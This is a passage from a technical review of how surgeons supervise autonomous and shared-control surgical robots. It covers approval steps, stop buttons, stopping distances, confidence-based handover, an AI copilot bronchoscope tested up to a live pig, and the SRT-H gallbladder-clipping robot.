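For the pig trials, Saeidi and colleagues added another approval step just before the robot fired the needle. By then the tool was around the tissue, so the operator could check whether the jaws held both layers of bowel and whether anything had slipped since planning.

This approval is also the last human decision that can affect the stitch. The robot fires the needle during a 1.143-second still period at the end of a breath, and the needle passes through the tissue in 0.5 seconds, so a surgeon who needs a second to react couldn't stop it in time. The robot uses tracking software to estimate when the tissue is still, and the software correctly identified the changes between moving and still tissue in about 92% of bench tests. An operator who is checking the position of the jaws may not notice when the software tracks the breathing incorrectly.

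STAR took about 55 minutes to join a phantom bowel, compared with about 32 minutes for surgeons teleoperating a da Vinci. Replanning and supervision accounted for almost 20 of the 23 extra minutes. Approvals may also become less useful over a join of more than 20 stitches, because a surgeon who has approved the first 20 without finding a problem may look less carefully at the next.

Some robots infer when the surgeon wants them to act instead of asking. Colan and colleagues list one that recognised the surgeon's gestures with 80% accuracy, which reduced how many voice commands the surgeon had to give. At that accuracy, a robot that treated gestures as permission to start would misread about one in five. That error rate might be tolerable for moving a camera, but it would be far too high for firing a needle or closing a clip.

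### Holding down a pedal

In hold-to-run control, the robot moves while the surgeon holds down a pedal or button and stops when the surgeon lets go. With a separate stop button, the robot keeps moving until someone presses the button.

Hold-to-run is a safeguard if the surgeon faints, leaves the console, or turns away and lifts the foot. It doesn't show that the surgeon is paying attention, because the surgeon can keep a foot on the pedal while looking elsewhere. It also does little to shorten reaction time, because the surgeon still has to see the error before releasing the pedal. A startled person may even press harder, so many industrial robots have a three-position switch that stops the machine if the operator lets go or squeezes hard.

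A pedal is most useful for slow, continuous movements such as cutting along a line. It adds little when STAR fires its needle, because the firing is over before a surgeon could release the pedal. Letting go during a longer stitch could leave the needle partway through the tissue.

### Watching with a stop button

A surgeon who watches the whole task can catch errors that no plan would reveal, such as tissue slipping from a grasper or a tool drifting off its path. But the tool keeps moving while the surgeon reacts and while the arm comes to rest. If it moves at constant speed throughout this time, it travels

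distance = speed × (reaction time + stopping time)

Suppose the tool moves at 5 mm/s, the surgeon takes 1.0 second to react and the arm takes 0.1 second to stop. The tool travels 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 mm after the error becomes visible. If a blood vessel is 2 mm away, the surgeon can prevent contact only when the tool is moving slower than 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8 mm/s. At higher speeds, preventing contact depends on an automatic limit.

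Better brakes would hardly reduce the tool's travel, because even if the arm stopped instantly, the tool would move 5 mm during the surgeon's one-second reaction time. This reaction time is for a surgeon who is already watching. If a distracted surgeon took two seconds to react, the tool would travel 10.5 mm before stopping. Experiments are needed to show how often supervising surgeons are already watching when they have to react.

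Slowing the robot also has a drawback, because a 20 mm movement that takes 4 seconds at 5 mm/s takes about 11 seconds at 1.8 mm/s. But the robot only has to move slowly near a vessel. Under the same assumptions, 10 mm/s is slow enough when the nearest vessel is more than 11 mm away, and the software can reduce the speed as the tool gets closer. This again requires the software to have the vessel's location.

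The surgeon must also be able to see the error. STAR's operator supervises through a two-dimensional picture, partly because the patterns the system projects to measure the tissue can be confusing to look at. Saeidi and colleagues consider this picture sufficient because the robot takes its own measurements in three dimensions. That is reasonable for noticing a missed stitch afterwards but less convincing for preventing a shallow one, since depth is hard to judge in a flat picture.

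### Letting the surgeon set the pace

Letting the surgeon control the speed of an automated task makes sense if that speed determines whether the surgeon can intervene in time. The system in *A paced shared-control teleoperated architecture for supervised automation of multilateral surgical tasks* (Shamaei et al., 2015) has two adjustable settings. An "aggressiveness factor" sets the pace of the automated task. A "dominance factor" divides authority between the surgeon and the software, and lets the surgeon take control of the robot at any time.

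A surgeon who trusts the robot's path but is worried about a nearby vessel can lower the aggressiveness setting, which slows the robot but leaves it in charge. If the surgeon thinks the path is wrong, they need to change the dominance setting instead, because a slower robot would still cut in the wrong place.

Shamaei and colleagues tested the system on a task that needs two instruments, one to hold tissue taut and the other to cut it. A human operator did either the tensioning or the cutting, and the software did the other. They could finish faster than a person working alone. According to the summary by Colan and colleagues, the tests used a phantom, the software always completed its part, and most cuts stayed within 5 mm of the intended line. The result supports pacing as a way to organise the work, but an error of up to 5 mm would be unacceptable at any speed beside a vessel 2 mm away.

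A surgeon can also set the pace by feel. Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues, in *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, describe a robot at the German Aerospace Center that follows a planned path while the surgeon's handle remains active. The software moves an imaginary point along the path and pulls the tool after it with an imaginary spring. A constant force drives the point forward, and any force from the surgeon's hand along the path adds to or subtracts from it. Once the motion is steady, the speed is

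v = (f_drive + f_hand) / D

where D is the damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the driving force is 2 newtons and the damping is 0.4 newtons for each millimetre per second. The tool then moves at 5 mm/s. If the surgeon pulls back with 1 newton, it slows to 2.5 mm/s, and a steady pull of 2 newtons holds it still. Pushing forward with 1 newton raises the speed to 7.5 mm/s.

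Controlling the robot's speed through the handle is quicker and more natural than adjusting a setting on a screen. But a surgeon who accidentally leans on the handle also speeds up the robot, so the design needs a separate maximum speed.

### Limits that need no human reaction

With an automatic limit, the arm's stopping distance no longer depends on the surgeon's reaction time. In the earlier illustration, an arm that begins to stop immediately travels 0.5 mm. If the sensors and software first need 0.1 second to detect the problem, it travels 1 mm, still within the 2 mm margin.

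A speed limit is the simplest safeguard, and it works even when the robot's model of the anatomy is wrong. Saeidi and colleagues ran STAR under conservative speed limits to reduce the forces between the tool and the opening in the abdomen and make collisions less likely. But a slow tool can still reach the wrong place, so a speed limit only gives other safeguards more time to work.

A workspace limit stops the tool at a boundary, as the forbidden regions of shared control do. Hagmann and colleagues tested such a boundary with a simulated instrument moving on its own, with nobody touching the handle. When the instrument reached a virtual wall, it slowed to a stop because the force from the wall balanced the force driving it along the path. The driving force stayed on, so the tool would start moving again if the wall disappeared. In an operation, it would be safer for the software to switch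 off the driving force as well, and to restart only when the surgeon agrees.

STAR's software also makes the shaft of its tool pivot about the opening in the abdomen, so that the robot doesn't drag the tool sideways through the abdominal wall. This restriction depends on the position of the opening, which is easier to establish than the position of a duct hidden under fat.

Force limits can catch errors that the cameras miss, such as a thread pulled too tight, but only if the robot can measure the force on the tissue, which STAR can't do. Its sensor sits where the tool joins the arm and measures three forces and three torques. Even after the software has estimated the tool's weight, at least seven quantities are unknown: two forces and two torques at the abdominal opening, and three forces at the tip. Seven unknowns can't be calculated from six measurements, so the robot can't determine whether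 a high reading comes from the bowel or the abdominal wall. Saeidi and colleagues plan to put a sensor near the tip. They also want a sensor that detects whether both layers of bowel are in the jaws before the needle fires, which would relieve the operator of one check.

None of these limits can recognise a wrong goal, such as a main bile duct mistaken for the cystic duct.

### Takeover by the surgeon

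Stopping the robot doesn't repair damage. If an artery is bleeding, the surgeon needs control of the instruments to close it. Takeover is the only point of control that lets the surgeon correct a developing problem, but it can't undo a cut or help with damage nobody has noticed.

A takeover can also cause an error. Suppose the robot has moved the tool 30 mm to the left while the surgeon's handle has stayed still. If the software then makes the tool match the handle, the tool will jump 30 mm to the right. According to Hagmann and colleagues, an earlier system by Ferraguti and colleagues switches to teleoperation quickly and stably and compensates for this difference. One way to compensate is to treat the handle's position at takeover as the new starting point, so that only later hand movements move the tool.

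Hagmann and colleagues' own system makes the change gradual by surrounding the path with an invisible corridor. During the automated task, the corridor has no width and a driving force moves the tool along it. When the surgeon switches to shared control, the driving force drops to zero and the corridor widens to a size the surgeon has chosen. The surgeon can then move the tool freely inside the corridor and feels resistance at its edge. In full teleoperation, the corridor widens and moves with the tool, so the surgeon feels no guidance. The corridor is already in place if the surgeon wants to return to a more automated mode.

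With the mass and damping Hagmann and colleagues chose, the imaginary point loses most of its speed within a few milliseconds after the driving force ends. The mechanical arm takes longer to slow down, but the software adds almost no delay. In one experiment, they switched repeatedly between shared control and automated motion, and the simulated tool followed a smooth path. They also completed peg-transfer and suturing exercises with real robotic arms. These experiments tested technical feasibility and don't show how well a surgeon would manage a sudden takeover during bleeding.

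Even after a smooth takeover, the surgeon may not know how far the needle has gone or how hard the other instrument is pulling on the thread. A surgeon who had been sewing by hand would already know most of this, but one who takes over from the robot has to work it out from the screen. A display of the robot's current step and next movement is therefore useful throughout the task.

### Takeover requested by the robot

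The robot can sometimes detect a problem before the surgeon does. After each stitch, STAR takes a new picture of the markers and compares it with one from the start of the plan. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software suggests a new plan. A shift that large is more than half the size of the tool's jaws, so the robot would probably misplace the next stitch under the old plan. Small movements add up because STAR always compares against the first picture, so ten shifts of 0.4 mm in the same direction count as 4 mm and trigger the suggestion.

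The check would miss a shift of 2.9 mm, or a change in the shape of the tissue between two markers that moved neither of them. The robot also runs the check only after completing a stitch. Most importantly, a robot can alert the surgeon only to a problem it can detect, so it wouldn't flag a duct it had misidentified with high confidence.

The robot should usually stop before prompting the surgeon to take over. If it kept moving at 5 mm/s while the surgeon took four seconds to understand the message and grasp the handles, the tool would travel 20 mm. Hagmann and colleagues require the user to acknowledge every change of autonomy level, in either direction. This prevents automated movements from starting by accident and stops the robot from handing control to someone who isn't ready. The robot also needs a safe way to wait if the surgeon doesn't respond.

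### When stopping is unsafe

The robot can easily wait when its tool is in open space or between two stitches, but waiting is much harder when a needle is halfway through tissue. The patient's breathing moves the tissue while the stationary robot holds the needle rigidly in place, so the needle would pull at its hole with every breath. In the phantom tests, Saeidi and colleagues imitated breathing by moving the bowel with an amplitude of 3 mm, 14 times a minute.

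The robot could instead finish the stitch, withdraw the needle or move the needle with the tissue. Finishing makes sense if the needle is in the right place and only the next step is in doubt, but it makes things worse if the needle is heading into a vessel. Withdrawing may tear the tissue if the needle is curved and the robot no longer knows its angle. Moving with the tissue requires tracking, and the robot may have stopped because it lost tracking. STAR avoids much of this problem by firing the needle quickly while the tissue is still and checking the tissue only between stitches.

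An open blood vessel is worse, because the patient's condition deteriorates even if the robot does nothing. If, for example, a vessel loses 2 millilitres of blood a second and the surgeon needs 15 seconds to take over, the patient loses 30 millilitres, and the blood may hide the vessel from the surgeon and the cameras.

The right way to stop also depends on the instrument. A grasper that is pulling too hard on the bowel should relax, while a clamp on a bleeding artery should stay closed, so a single command that switches off the motors or opens every jaw would be dangerous. Designers have to decide in advance what each instrument should do if the robot stops at a given stage of a task. They should avoid handing the robot any stage that has no safe stopping point unless the surgeon can take over immediately.

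### Handover by confidence

A system can predict whether the surgeon or the robot will perform the next part of a task better, rather than wait for something to go wrong. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues developed this approach in *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018). The task was to cut flat patterns in pig fat with an electrically heated tool while blood covered part of the pattern.

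The researchers first measured how accurately a human operator and the robot could each follow a pattern. They used the results to build a confidence model for each, along with a function that allocates control between them. Confidence here means expected performance under given conditions, not how sure the surgeon feels. Maryland Today's *Tag-team Robot Surgery*, the University of Maryland's account of the research, reports that the robot was steadier and more accurate on clear straight lines and circles, but couldn't work out where to cut when there was a lot of blood. The human could still rely on judgement and experience.

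Control passes between the robot and the surgeon when the one in control is expected to do worse than the other, as when the tool reaches the blood-covered part of the line. In a hypothetical example, the robot's expected error is 0.5 mm where the line is clear and 3 mm where blood covers it, while the surgeon's is 1 mm and 1.5 mm. A simple switching rule would give the robot the clear part and the surgeon the rest.

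The available accounts differ on how complete this handover is. Maryland Today describes control going either to the human or to the robot. A related patent application, *Confidence-Based Robotically-Assisted Surgery System* (2021), describes the operator and the software producing commands in parallel. Allocation functions, calculated from models of their errors, then shape the command that the robot receives, which would be closer to blending. If each side's share were inversely proportional to its expected error, the robot in the example would have two thirds of the control on the clear line and one third under blood. With a one-third share, a robot that had lost the line and was steering 3 mm to one side would still pull the cut about 1 mm off course. A complete switch avoids this but makes the handover more abrupt.

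Compared with purely manual control, the combined system improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's working time to 44%. The reduction in manual work is more impressive than the modest gain in accuracy, but the surgeon still has to watch while the robot cuts and be ready for the next handover. Cutting flat patterns in pig fat is also much easier than operating on a patient, since nothing vital lies beneath the line and there is no complicated anatomy.

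The method bases its confidence on earlier performance, so it is reliable only under conditions similar to those measured, and more accurate cutting wouldn't change that. If the models account for blood but not for smoke or charred tissue, the robot may keep control when it shouldn't. The model of the surgeon can also be wrong, since a tired surgeon may perform worse than the measurements predict.

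Later projects have extended the idea to suturing. *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure* (Kam, Saeidi and colleagues, 2021) applies it to closing the top of the vagina after the womb is removed. The system shifts control between a surgeon teleoperating the robot and software that moves it autonomously.

*Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses confidence as in command blending, as a measure of how certain the robot's prediction of the surgeon's intent is. For example, while the surgeon positions the needle, the robot guides it to a fixed height above the tissue, and the surgeon chooses the entry point.

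### A copilot that shows its reasoning

A surgeon who sees only a single confidence value can tell that something may be wrong, but not what it is. Wang and colleagues propose a copilot that could also give reasons. It would use two neural networks. The first, a reasoning model, would take the surgeon's spoken or written instruction and the camera images, and work out a goal for each instrument. The second, a motion model, would turn those goals and other sensor data into changes of position, angle and speed.

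A surgeon removing a growth from the lining of the gut could tell the copilot to pull a flap of tissue taut with the forceps. The reasoning model would calculate the direction of the pull from the shape of the flap, the positions of the instruments and the best area to cut. The motion model would then carry out the pull.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the system should reason at length only when the situation is risky or ambiguous. It would normally hide its reasoning to save time, but show it when confidence is low or the surgeon asks. Uncertainty would also tighten the limits on movement. If smoke or blood covered the camera, the copilot would rely more on scans taken before the operation and act more cautiously.

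Wang and colleagues have not tested the combined system, but they cite earlier work in which a model derived detailed motion instructions from simple commands and endoscopic images, which gives some support to the first half of the design. They acknowledge that responding in less than a second is still a goal for future research, and that smaller, faster models may reason less reliably. In the stopping-distance example, a second of computation would allow as much movement as a second of human delay, so the reasoning model would have to run before a movement or alongside faster automatic limits.

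Showing the copilot's reasoning could improve plan approval. If the copilot displays "clip the cystic duct" but outlines the main bile duct, the surgeon can see the mistake before the robot acts. However, the copilot would show its reasoning only when it was unsure or someone asked, so a confident mistake could go unexplained. The robot would also need to pause safely while the surgeon read and considered the explanation.

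Because the explanation comes from the reasoning model and the movement from the motion model, a correct explanation could accompany a faulty movement. A useful test would be to put deliberate errors into both models and count how many of each kind surgeons catch in time, with and without the explanation.

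## A copilot bronchoscope tested from simulation to a live pig

Wang and colleagues propose a copilot, but engineers and doctors at Zhejiang University in China have built one for a narrower job, steering a camera through the lungs. In *AI co-pilot bronchoscope robot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report testing it in simulation, on silicone phantoms and in a live pig. They conclude that it lets novice doctors examine lungs as safely and skilfully as experienced ones.

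A bronchoscope is a thin, flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The doctor passes it through the mouth or nose into the windpipe, which divides into two main bronchi and then into smaller branches. Doctors number these branches by generation, so a fifth-generation bronchus lies about five forks below the windpipe. At each fork, the doctor must choose the right opening. Between forks, the tip should stay near the middle of the airway, where the view is best and the tip is least likely to injure the lining.

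Hospitals already use teleoperated robotic bronchoscopes such as Ion and Monarch. Zhang and colleagues wanted a cheaper robot that doctors with little experience could use, because many poorer regions have few specialists.

### Five commands

The doctor sits at a console and moves a control into one of five regions: left, right, up, down or forward. A neural network uses this command and the current camera image to calculate how fast the bronchoscope's tip should turn in each direction. Four motors pull cables inside the tube to bend the tip. The network repeats the calculation as new images arrive, which keeps the tip centred while the airway curves and moves with breathing.

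Zhang and colleagues based this design on how doctors steer. A doctor has a far target, which is the branch to examine next, and a near target, which is the middle of the airway just ahead. With the copilot, the doctor roughly indicates the far target and the network steers precisely towards the near one. The doctor and the network both affect how the tip bends, so they divide the work more by the size of the decision than by the direction of movement.

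The network works from the live image and needs no map of the patient during the examination, so registration error can't affect it. But it has no information about which branch leads to a tumour, so if the doctor chooses the wrong branch, the copilot will keep the tip centred in it.

### Why the network has five branches

One part of the network reduces each image to 512 numbers that describe the airway. Five small networks follow, one for each command, and the doctor's command selects which one calculates the steering.

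This structure matters most at a fork, where the same image can call for opposite movements depending on the command. A network trained on the images alone would average the left and right turns and head for the ridge between the two openings, a fault similar to the averaging in command blending. With separate branches, the "left" branch trains only on examples where the command was left.

The network also learns to estimate the distance to each point in the image. The robot doesn't need these distances to steer, but learning to estimate them encourages the shared part of the network to represent the airway's three-dimensional shape.

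### A program as the teacher

Zhang and colleagues needed many images labelled with the correct steering to train the network. They wrote a program, which they call an artificial expert, to generate the labels in virtual airways built from CT scans. Doctors would have taken a long time to label the images by hand, and might have done so inconsistently.

The program has the exact position of the simulated tip and a line through the centre of each airway. It picks a point a short way ahead on this line, and the correct steering is the turn that would aim the tip at that point. It uses a second point farther ahead to work out which command a doctor would have given.

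Suppose the near point is 5 mm ahead and 1 mm to the right, so the correct steering is about 11 degrees to the right. If the far point is 15 mm ahead and 8 mm to the right, it lies about 28 degrees off the tip's current direction. If "forward" covers angles up to, say, 20 degrees, the program would label the command "right".

Images taken along the centreline aren't enough to train the network, because they only show the view from a well-placed tip. In use, a small steering error would give the network an off-centre view unlike any in its training, which could lead to a larger error and eventually a collision.

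The researchers dealt with this using DAgger (dataset aggregation). They let the partly trained network steer the simulated bronchoscope, and the artificial expert labelled every image from the run with the correct steering. They added these images to the training data, trained the network again and repeated the process. The data therefore came to include the network's own mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger would be laborious with a human teacher, who would have to label each frame of each run, but a program can do this quickly.

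### From rendered images to real ones

The simulated airways were smooth and pink, unlike those in real bronchoscopy videos, so Zhang and colleagues trained another network to redraw the simulated images in a realistic style. They trained it in competition with a network that classified images as redrawn or real, which avoided the need to match each simulated image with a real one of the same place.

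Repainting can move or remove an airway opening, which would make the steering label incorrect. To prevent this, the researchers required that another network be able to recover the original distances from the repainted image. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, their method scored 0.96 for images in the style of a live animal's airway, while an existing method scored 0.78.

The real images behind this "clinical" style came from live pigs. That made sense for a test in a pig, but a version for patients would need to be trained on human recordings, which hospitals have plenty of.

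The researchers also randomly varied the lighting, colours and rotation of the airway so that the network wouldn't depend on any of them. Similarly, when the simulated tip was less than 1 mm from the wall, they sometimes replaced the doctor's correct command with a wrong one but kept the label for safe steering.

The network thus learned to prioritize safe steering over the doctor's command when the tip is close to the wall. This protects the patient if the doctor steers the wrong way, but it could obstruct a doctor who wants a close look at a suspicious patch on the wall. The robot can switch to plain teleoperation for such an inspection. Unlike a virtual fixture, this protection has no defined boundary or force, so it is harder to predict exactly when the network will deviate from a command.

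### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues trained the network in two virtual airways and tested it on 60 paths through a third, which extended to fifth-generation bronchi. They compared five ways of training it:

| Training images | Paths completed | Average distance from the intended path |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 31.8% | 3.36 mm |
| Repainted with the existing method | 71.8% | 2.57 mm |
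| Repainted with the new method | 80.0% | 1.37 mm |
| Simulated with realistic textures | 81.8% | 1.23 mm |
| Repainted with the new method, plus random variation | 93.3% | 1.04 mm |

Making the images realistic produced most of the improvement. Adding random variation then raised the number of completed paths from 48 to 56 out of 60. This is good evidence that the training method works, especially as the network did better than one trained directly on realistic textures.

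The 60 paths all start in the same windpipe and many share their upper branches, so they are less varied than one might expect from the number, though the researchers also tried the network on airway models from ten patients. In the simulation, the commands presumably came from the artificial expert, so the results reflect a doctor who always picks the right direction at the right time.

### Results in phantoms and a pig

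For the bench tests, the researchers made two silicone phantoms from human CT scans and moved them mechanically to imitate breathing at 15 breaths a minute. Three people operated the robot. The expert was a chief doctor with more than 20 years of experience and more than 200 cases a year. The second was an attending doctor with less than five years of experience and fewer than 100 cases a year, and the third was a medical intern who had never performed a bronchoscopy.

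The main measure was image error, the distance in pixels between the centers of the airway and the image. On one path, the intern worked without the copilot and reduced the error from 62.39 to 43.54 pixels over three attempts. The expert, also without the copilot, had an error of 31.45 pixels. The attending doctor, using the copilot, had an error of 17.63 pixels on the first attempt.

The expert and the attending doctor then followed two more paths in each phantom. In the first phantom, the average error was 19.14 pixels for the attending doctor with the copilot and 38.84 for the expert without it. In the second, the expert's error grew in the deeper airways, while the assisted doctor's stayed low.

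The same two doctors steered the bronchoscope along two paths in the lungs of a three-month-old minipig. Both got beyond the fifth generation of airway branches, where the airways were about 2.5 mm wide. The robot has a 3.3 mm tube with an instrument channel and a 2.1 mm tube without one. The doctors presumably used the thinner tube at that depth, in which case they could not have passed a biopsy instrument through it.

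Over eight trials in the pig, the average error was 11.38 pixels for the doctor using the copilot and 16.26 pixels for the expert. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the average position error with the copilot was below 0.73 mm in every procedure. If pixels convert to millimetres roughly in proportion, the two doctors' average errors in the pig differed by at most about 0.3 mm.

Forces on the robot's cables were also generally lower and steadier with the copilot. This suggests smoother steering, but cable force isn't the same as force on the airway wall.

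The assisted doctor also intervened significantly less often. However, the researchers counted an intervention whenever the doctor's hand action changed from one recorded moment to the next. A doctor who steers continuously makes small changes almost all the time, while one who chooses among five commands can leave the control in the same region for several seconds. Some of the reduction therefore comes from the type of control and would probably appear even if the network steered badly.

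### Do novices match experts?

The results show that the network keeps the tip centred well, including in a breathing animal, but not that it brings novices up to the level of experts.

The "novice" who used the copilot was the attending doctor, who already had some experience and never performed the test without it. The only unassisted novice was the intern, so the difference between them could come from the copilot, the attending doctor's experience or ordinary differences between two people. On the first phantom path, the copilot added very little if the attending doctor's error without help would have been 20 pixels, but it made a large difference if that error would have been 45 pixels.

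The comparison with the expert has a similar problem, because experience with a hand-held bronchoscope may not transfer fully to a new console. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further study. The expert's error was 38.84 pixels in the first phantom but 16.26 in the pig, lower than the assisted doctor's error in that phantom. The airways differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the expert may have been getting used to the console.

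Measuring how well the tip stays centred also favours the copilot, because the network was built to keep it in the middle, while a doctor might move off centre on purpose to inspect the wall. Since the network does the fine steering, the intern might have achieved nearly the same error with it as the attending doctor or the expert. That would be useful in a copilot, but it would mean that the test measures the network's skill at one part of the job. The doctor would still have to recognise the anatomy, examine every branch and take a sample from the right place.

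The paper's narrow margins of error make its results look more certain than they are. For the pig test, Zhang and colleagues calculated them from 17,354 video frames with the copilot and 18,653 without it. Successive frames are almost identical, and all of them come from two doctors and one animal, so they are weak evidence of how other doctors would perform.

To isolate the copilot's effect, a study would have to compare how each doctor in a group performs on the same robot with and without it, in random order and on comparable paths. Testing whether novices match experts would also require a group of experts, given time to practise on the console, and a threshold, set in advance, for how small a gap counts as a match.

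A study of this kind is feasible. Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted bronchoscopy for the diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary diseases*, describe a trial in which 101 novice, intermediate and expert doctors each examined a phantom once with AI guidance and once without. Doctors at every level of experience examined more lung segments with guidance, and novices gained the most. The AI guided the doctors but didn't steer, so the result doesn't show how well the copilot would perform. But the number of segments examined is closer to what matters for a patient than centring is.

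### Later copilots and autonomous bronchoscopes

Research since January 2024 has mostly given the machine more of the work. *BronchoCopilot* (2024), despite its name, aims at autonomous bronchoscopy. It uses reinforcement learning and was tested only in simulation. *A novel handheld bronchoscope robot with human–robot shared control* keeps the doctor in continuous control of a light, cheap device. It combines the doctor's commands with software that picks out the airway in the image.

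In *AI search, physician removal* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several of the Zhejiang researchers moved to supervised autonomy with a robot that finds and removes objects people have inhaled. According to *Week 256* of Doctor Penguin, a medical AI newsletter, the robot searches the airways by itself, without a CT scan, and keeps a tree-shaped record of where it has been. When it finds the object, it alerts a doctor, who stops it and operates the forceps. The robot then withdraws with the object. In tests that included live pigs, it retrieved the object every time and took less than five minutes, compared with 42 minutes for a conventional CT-guided approach.

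This is a sensible division of work, because the robot does the repetitive search and the doctor performs the step most likely to injure tissue. The doctor also no longer has to choose each branch for the copilot, but still has to watch the search.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy*, also leave the choice of branch to the machine. Their software plans a route from a CT scan and renders the expected camera views along it. The robot steers to match each view in turn. A fast network handles most of the steering, and a slower system that includes a large multimodal model helps at difficult points such as forks. If the large model's suggested movement conflicts with the fast network's, another model predicts the camera view after each movement, and the robot makes the movement whose predicted view best matches the planned one.

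In three lungs removed from pigs, the robot succeeded on more than 80% of attempts for targets as deep as the eighth generation. Most failures occurred when mucus stuck to the lens or bubbles hid the opening. In a live pig, the robot reached all seven targets and stopped an average of 4.90 mm from where a senior doctor had stopped, compared with 3.92 mm for a junior doctor. This comparison is more informative than the one in the copilot study because both doctors worked unassisted, so the difference between them shows how much variation to expect between people. As Wu and colleagues note, the comparison doesn't establish clinical equivalence.

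The robot took 417 seconds on average, compared with 177 for the senior doctor and 334 for the junior. Wu and colleagues attribute the robot's slowness mainly to a deliberate three-second safety window for each step. However, the robot made about 241 movements in that time, or one every 1.7 seconds, so the full window can't have applied to every movement.

*A Dual‑Agent Learning Framework Enables Level 3+ Autonomous Robotic Bronchoscopy* describes a robot that needs neither a planned route nor external tracking. One part of its software chooses the next point to aim for and another steers towards it. The robot reached its targets without human input, both in ventilated lungs outside the body and in live dogs.

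A team from Ruijin Hospital and Shanghai Jiao Tong University has focused on cost. Zhang, Qing and colleagues at Ruijin describe a robotic arm that clamps onto a disposable bronchoscope, so only the bronchoscope needs replacing after each procedure. The AI learns from doctors' hand movements, muscle signals and the forces they apply, and the arm can advance, rotate, bend and lock the bronchoscope by itself. They call it a copilot but don't explain what the doctor controls while the arm is moving. They report "excellent operational precision and stability" in phantoms and animals but give no figures, so its performance can't be compared with the Zhejiang robot's.

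### What patient studies would have to measure

No published test of the Zhejiang, Ruijin or Shanghai Chest Hospital robots has gone beyond animals. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Bronchoscopy and Endobronchial Ultrasound (EBUS) for Lung Cancer*, a 2025 review, calls AI navigation in bronchoscopy largely experimental. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for breakthroughs in lung cancer management* repeats the claim that the Zhejiang copilot improves safety, but calls for studies of how AI-assisted bronchoscopy affects patients.

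AI that only advises the doctor has gone beyond animal testing. Zhang, Qing and colleagues describe a system that indicates during an examination which parts of the airway the camera has covered and which it may have missed. Ruijin Hospital and several others have evaluated it in clinical practice.

A copilot would eventually have to improve the outcomes doctors get when they steer the robot themselves. *Robotic Bronchoscopy Shows 87% Malignancy Sensitivity* (Pritchett, 2026) reports on the first 750 patients with a year of follow-up in a registry for the Ion robot. The procedure produced a diagnosis in 82.1% of cases and detected 87.3% of cancers. In a separate study of 1,904 patients, summarised in HealthDay's *Shape-Sensing Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy Safe for Identifying Lung Cancer* (2026), 2.8% had complications that needed treatment.

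With complications this rare, a safety benefit would be hard to detect. If a copilot halved the rate to 1.4%, a trial would need about 1,640 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of procedures that produce a diagnosis would take about 900 in each group. Better centring might not change that share, since the doctor still has to find the lesion and get a needle into it.

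## Robots that carry out tasks, tested on excised tissue and live animals

A robot that clips, cuts or sews changes tissue permanently, so its mistakes are harder to undo than those of a robot that steers a camera through the lungs and mostly has to avoid the surrounding tissue. Engineers have tested such tissue-altering robots on organs from dead pigs and on live animals. The best-known tests all succeeded, but they differ in how much people prepared beforehand, what counted as success and how often someone had to step in.

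### Clipping and cutting eight gallbladders

The best result on excised tissue comes from SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), software that moves the arms of a da Vinci robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that it completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested, none of which were in its training data.

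*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this stage into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same to the right tube. After each of the six clips and two cuts, the instrument goes back to its starting position, where a person can load a clip or change the tool. These returns are eight of the 17 tasks and presumably the easiest.

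SRT-H learned by imitating more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, gave the demonstrations by teleoperating the robot. To reuse each organ, they used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They made a real cut only on the last repetition of a cutting task, so the 34 gallbladders could have supplied at most 68 real cuts, two from each. The robot therefore had few examples of how tissue behaves when the scissors close, compared with thousands of how to approach a tube.

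### Corrections in words

SRT-H consists of two neural networks. One of them, the planner, takes the five latest images from the main camera every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It then outputs the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube; a correction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera; and a yes or no on whether the robot needs that correction.

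The second network receives the task if the answer is no, or the correction if it is yes. It combines this instruction with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments to produce about two seconds of movement.

To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the research assistants put it in bad positions, such as with a gripper that had missed the gallbladder, and then demonstrated how to correct them. The team's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows three recoveries by the trained robot. In one, the clip applier approaches both tubes until the planner redirects it to a single tube. In another, it overshoots its target, and in the third, the grasper misses the gallbladder. ZME Science reports an average of six self-corrections per gallbladder.

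The planner chose the right next task 97% of the time and correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, from 18 kinds of movement, only 70% of the time. The robot could still finish the task on every gallbladder because a wrong instruction lasts only until the planner processes the next images, three seconds later. That delay can be too long near a blood vessel, because at 5 mm/s, the speed used in earlier illustrations, an instrument could travel 15 mm in the wrong direction before a new instruction arrived.

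Some mistakes also cannot be corrected. If the clip applier drifts to one side, the robot loses a few seconds, but no instruction can rejoin a tube after a wrong cut. The team says it wants the robot to recover from small, non-critical errors, which is sensible but leaves critical errors to other safeguards. According to ZME Science, the researchers are considering uncertainty estimates that would show when the robot's decisions may be unreliable, an idea related to STAR's confidence-based handover. A person can already override SRT-H by voice or touchscreen.

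In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot's instruments moved more smoothly and travelled a shorter distance, but the robot was nearly 41% slower. A task that took the surgeon five minutes would take the robot about seven, which matters little in a much longer operation. The researchers modified the instruments to make the same motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and robot could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measures how well each moved the instruments, not how well the clips held.

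### What people did for the robot

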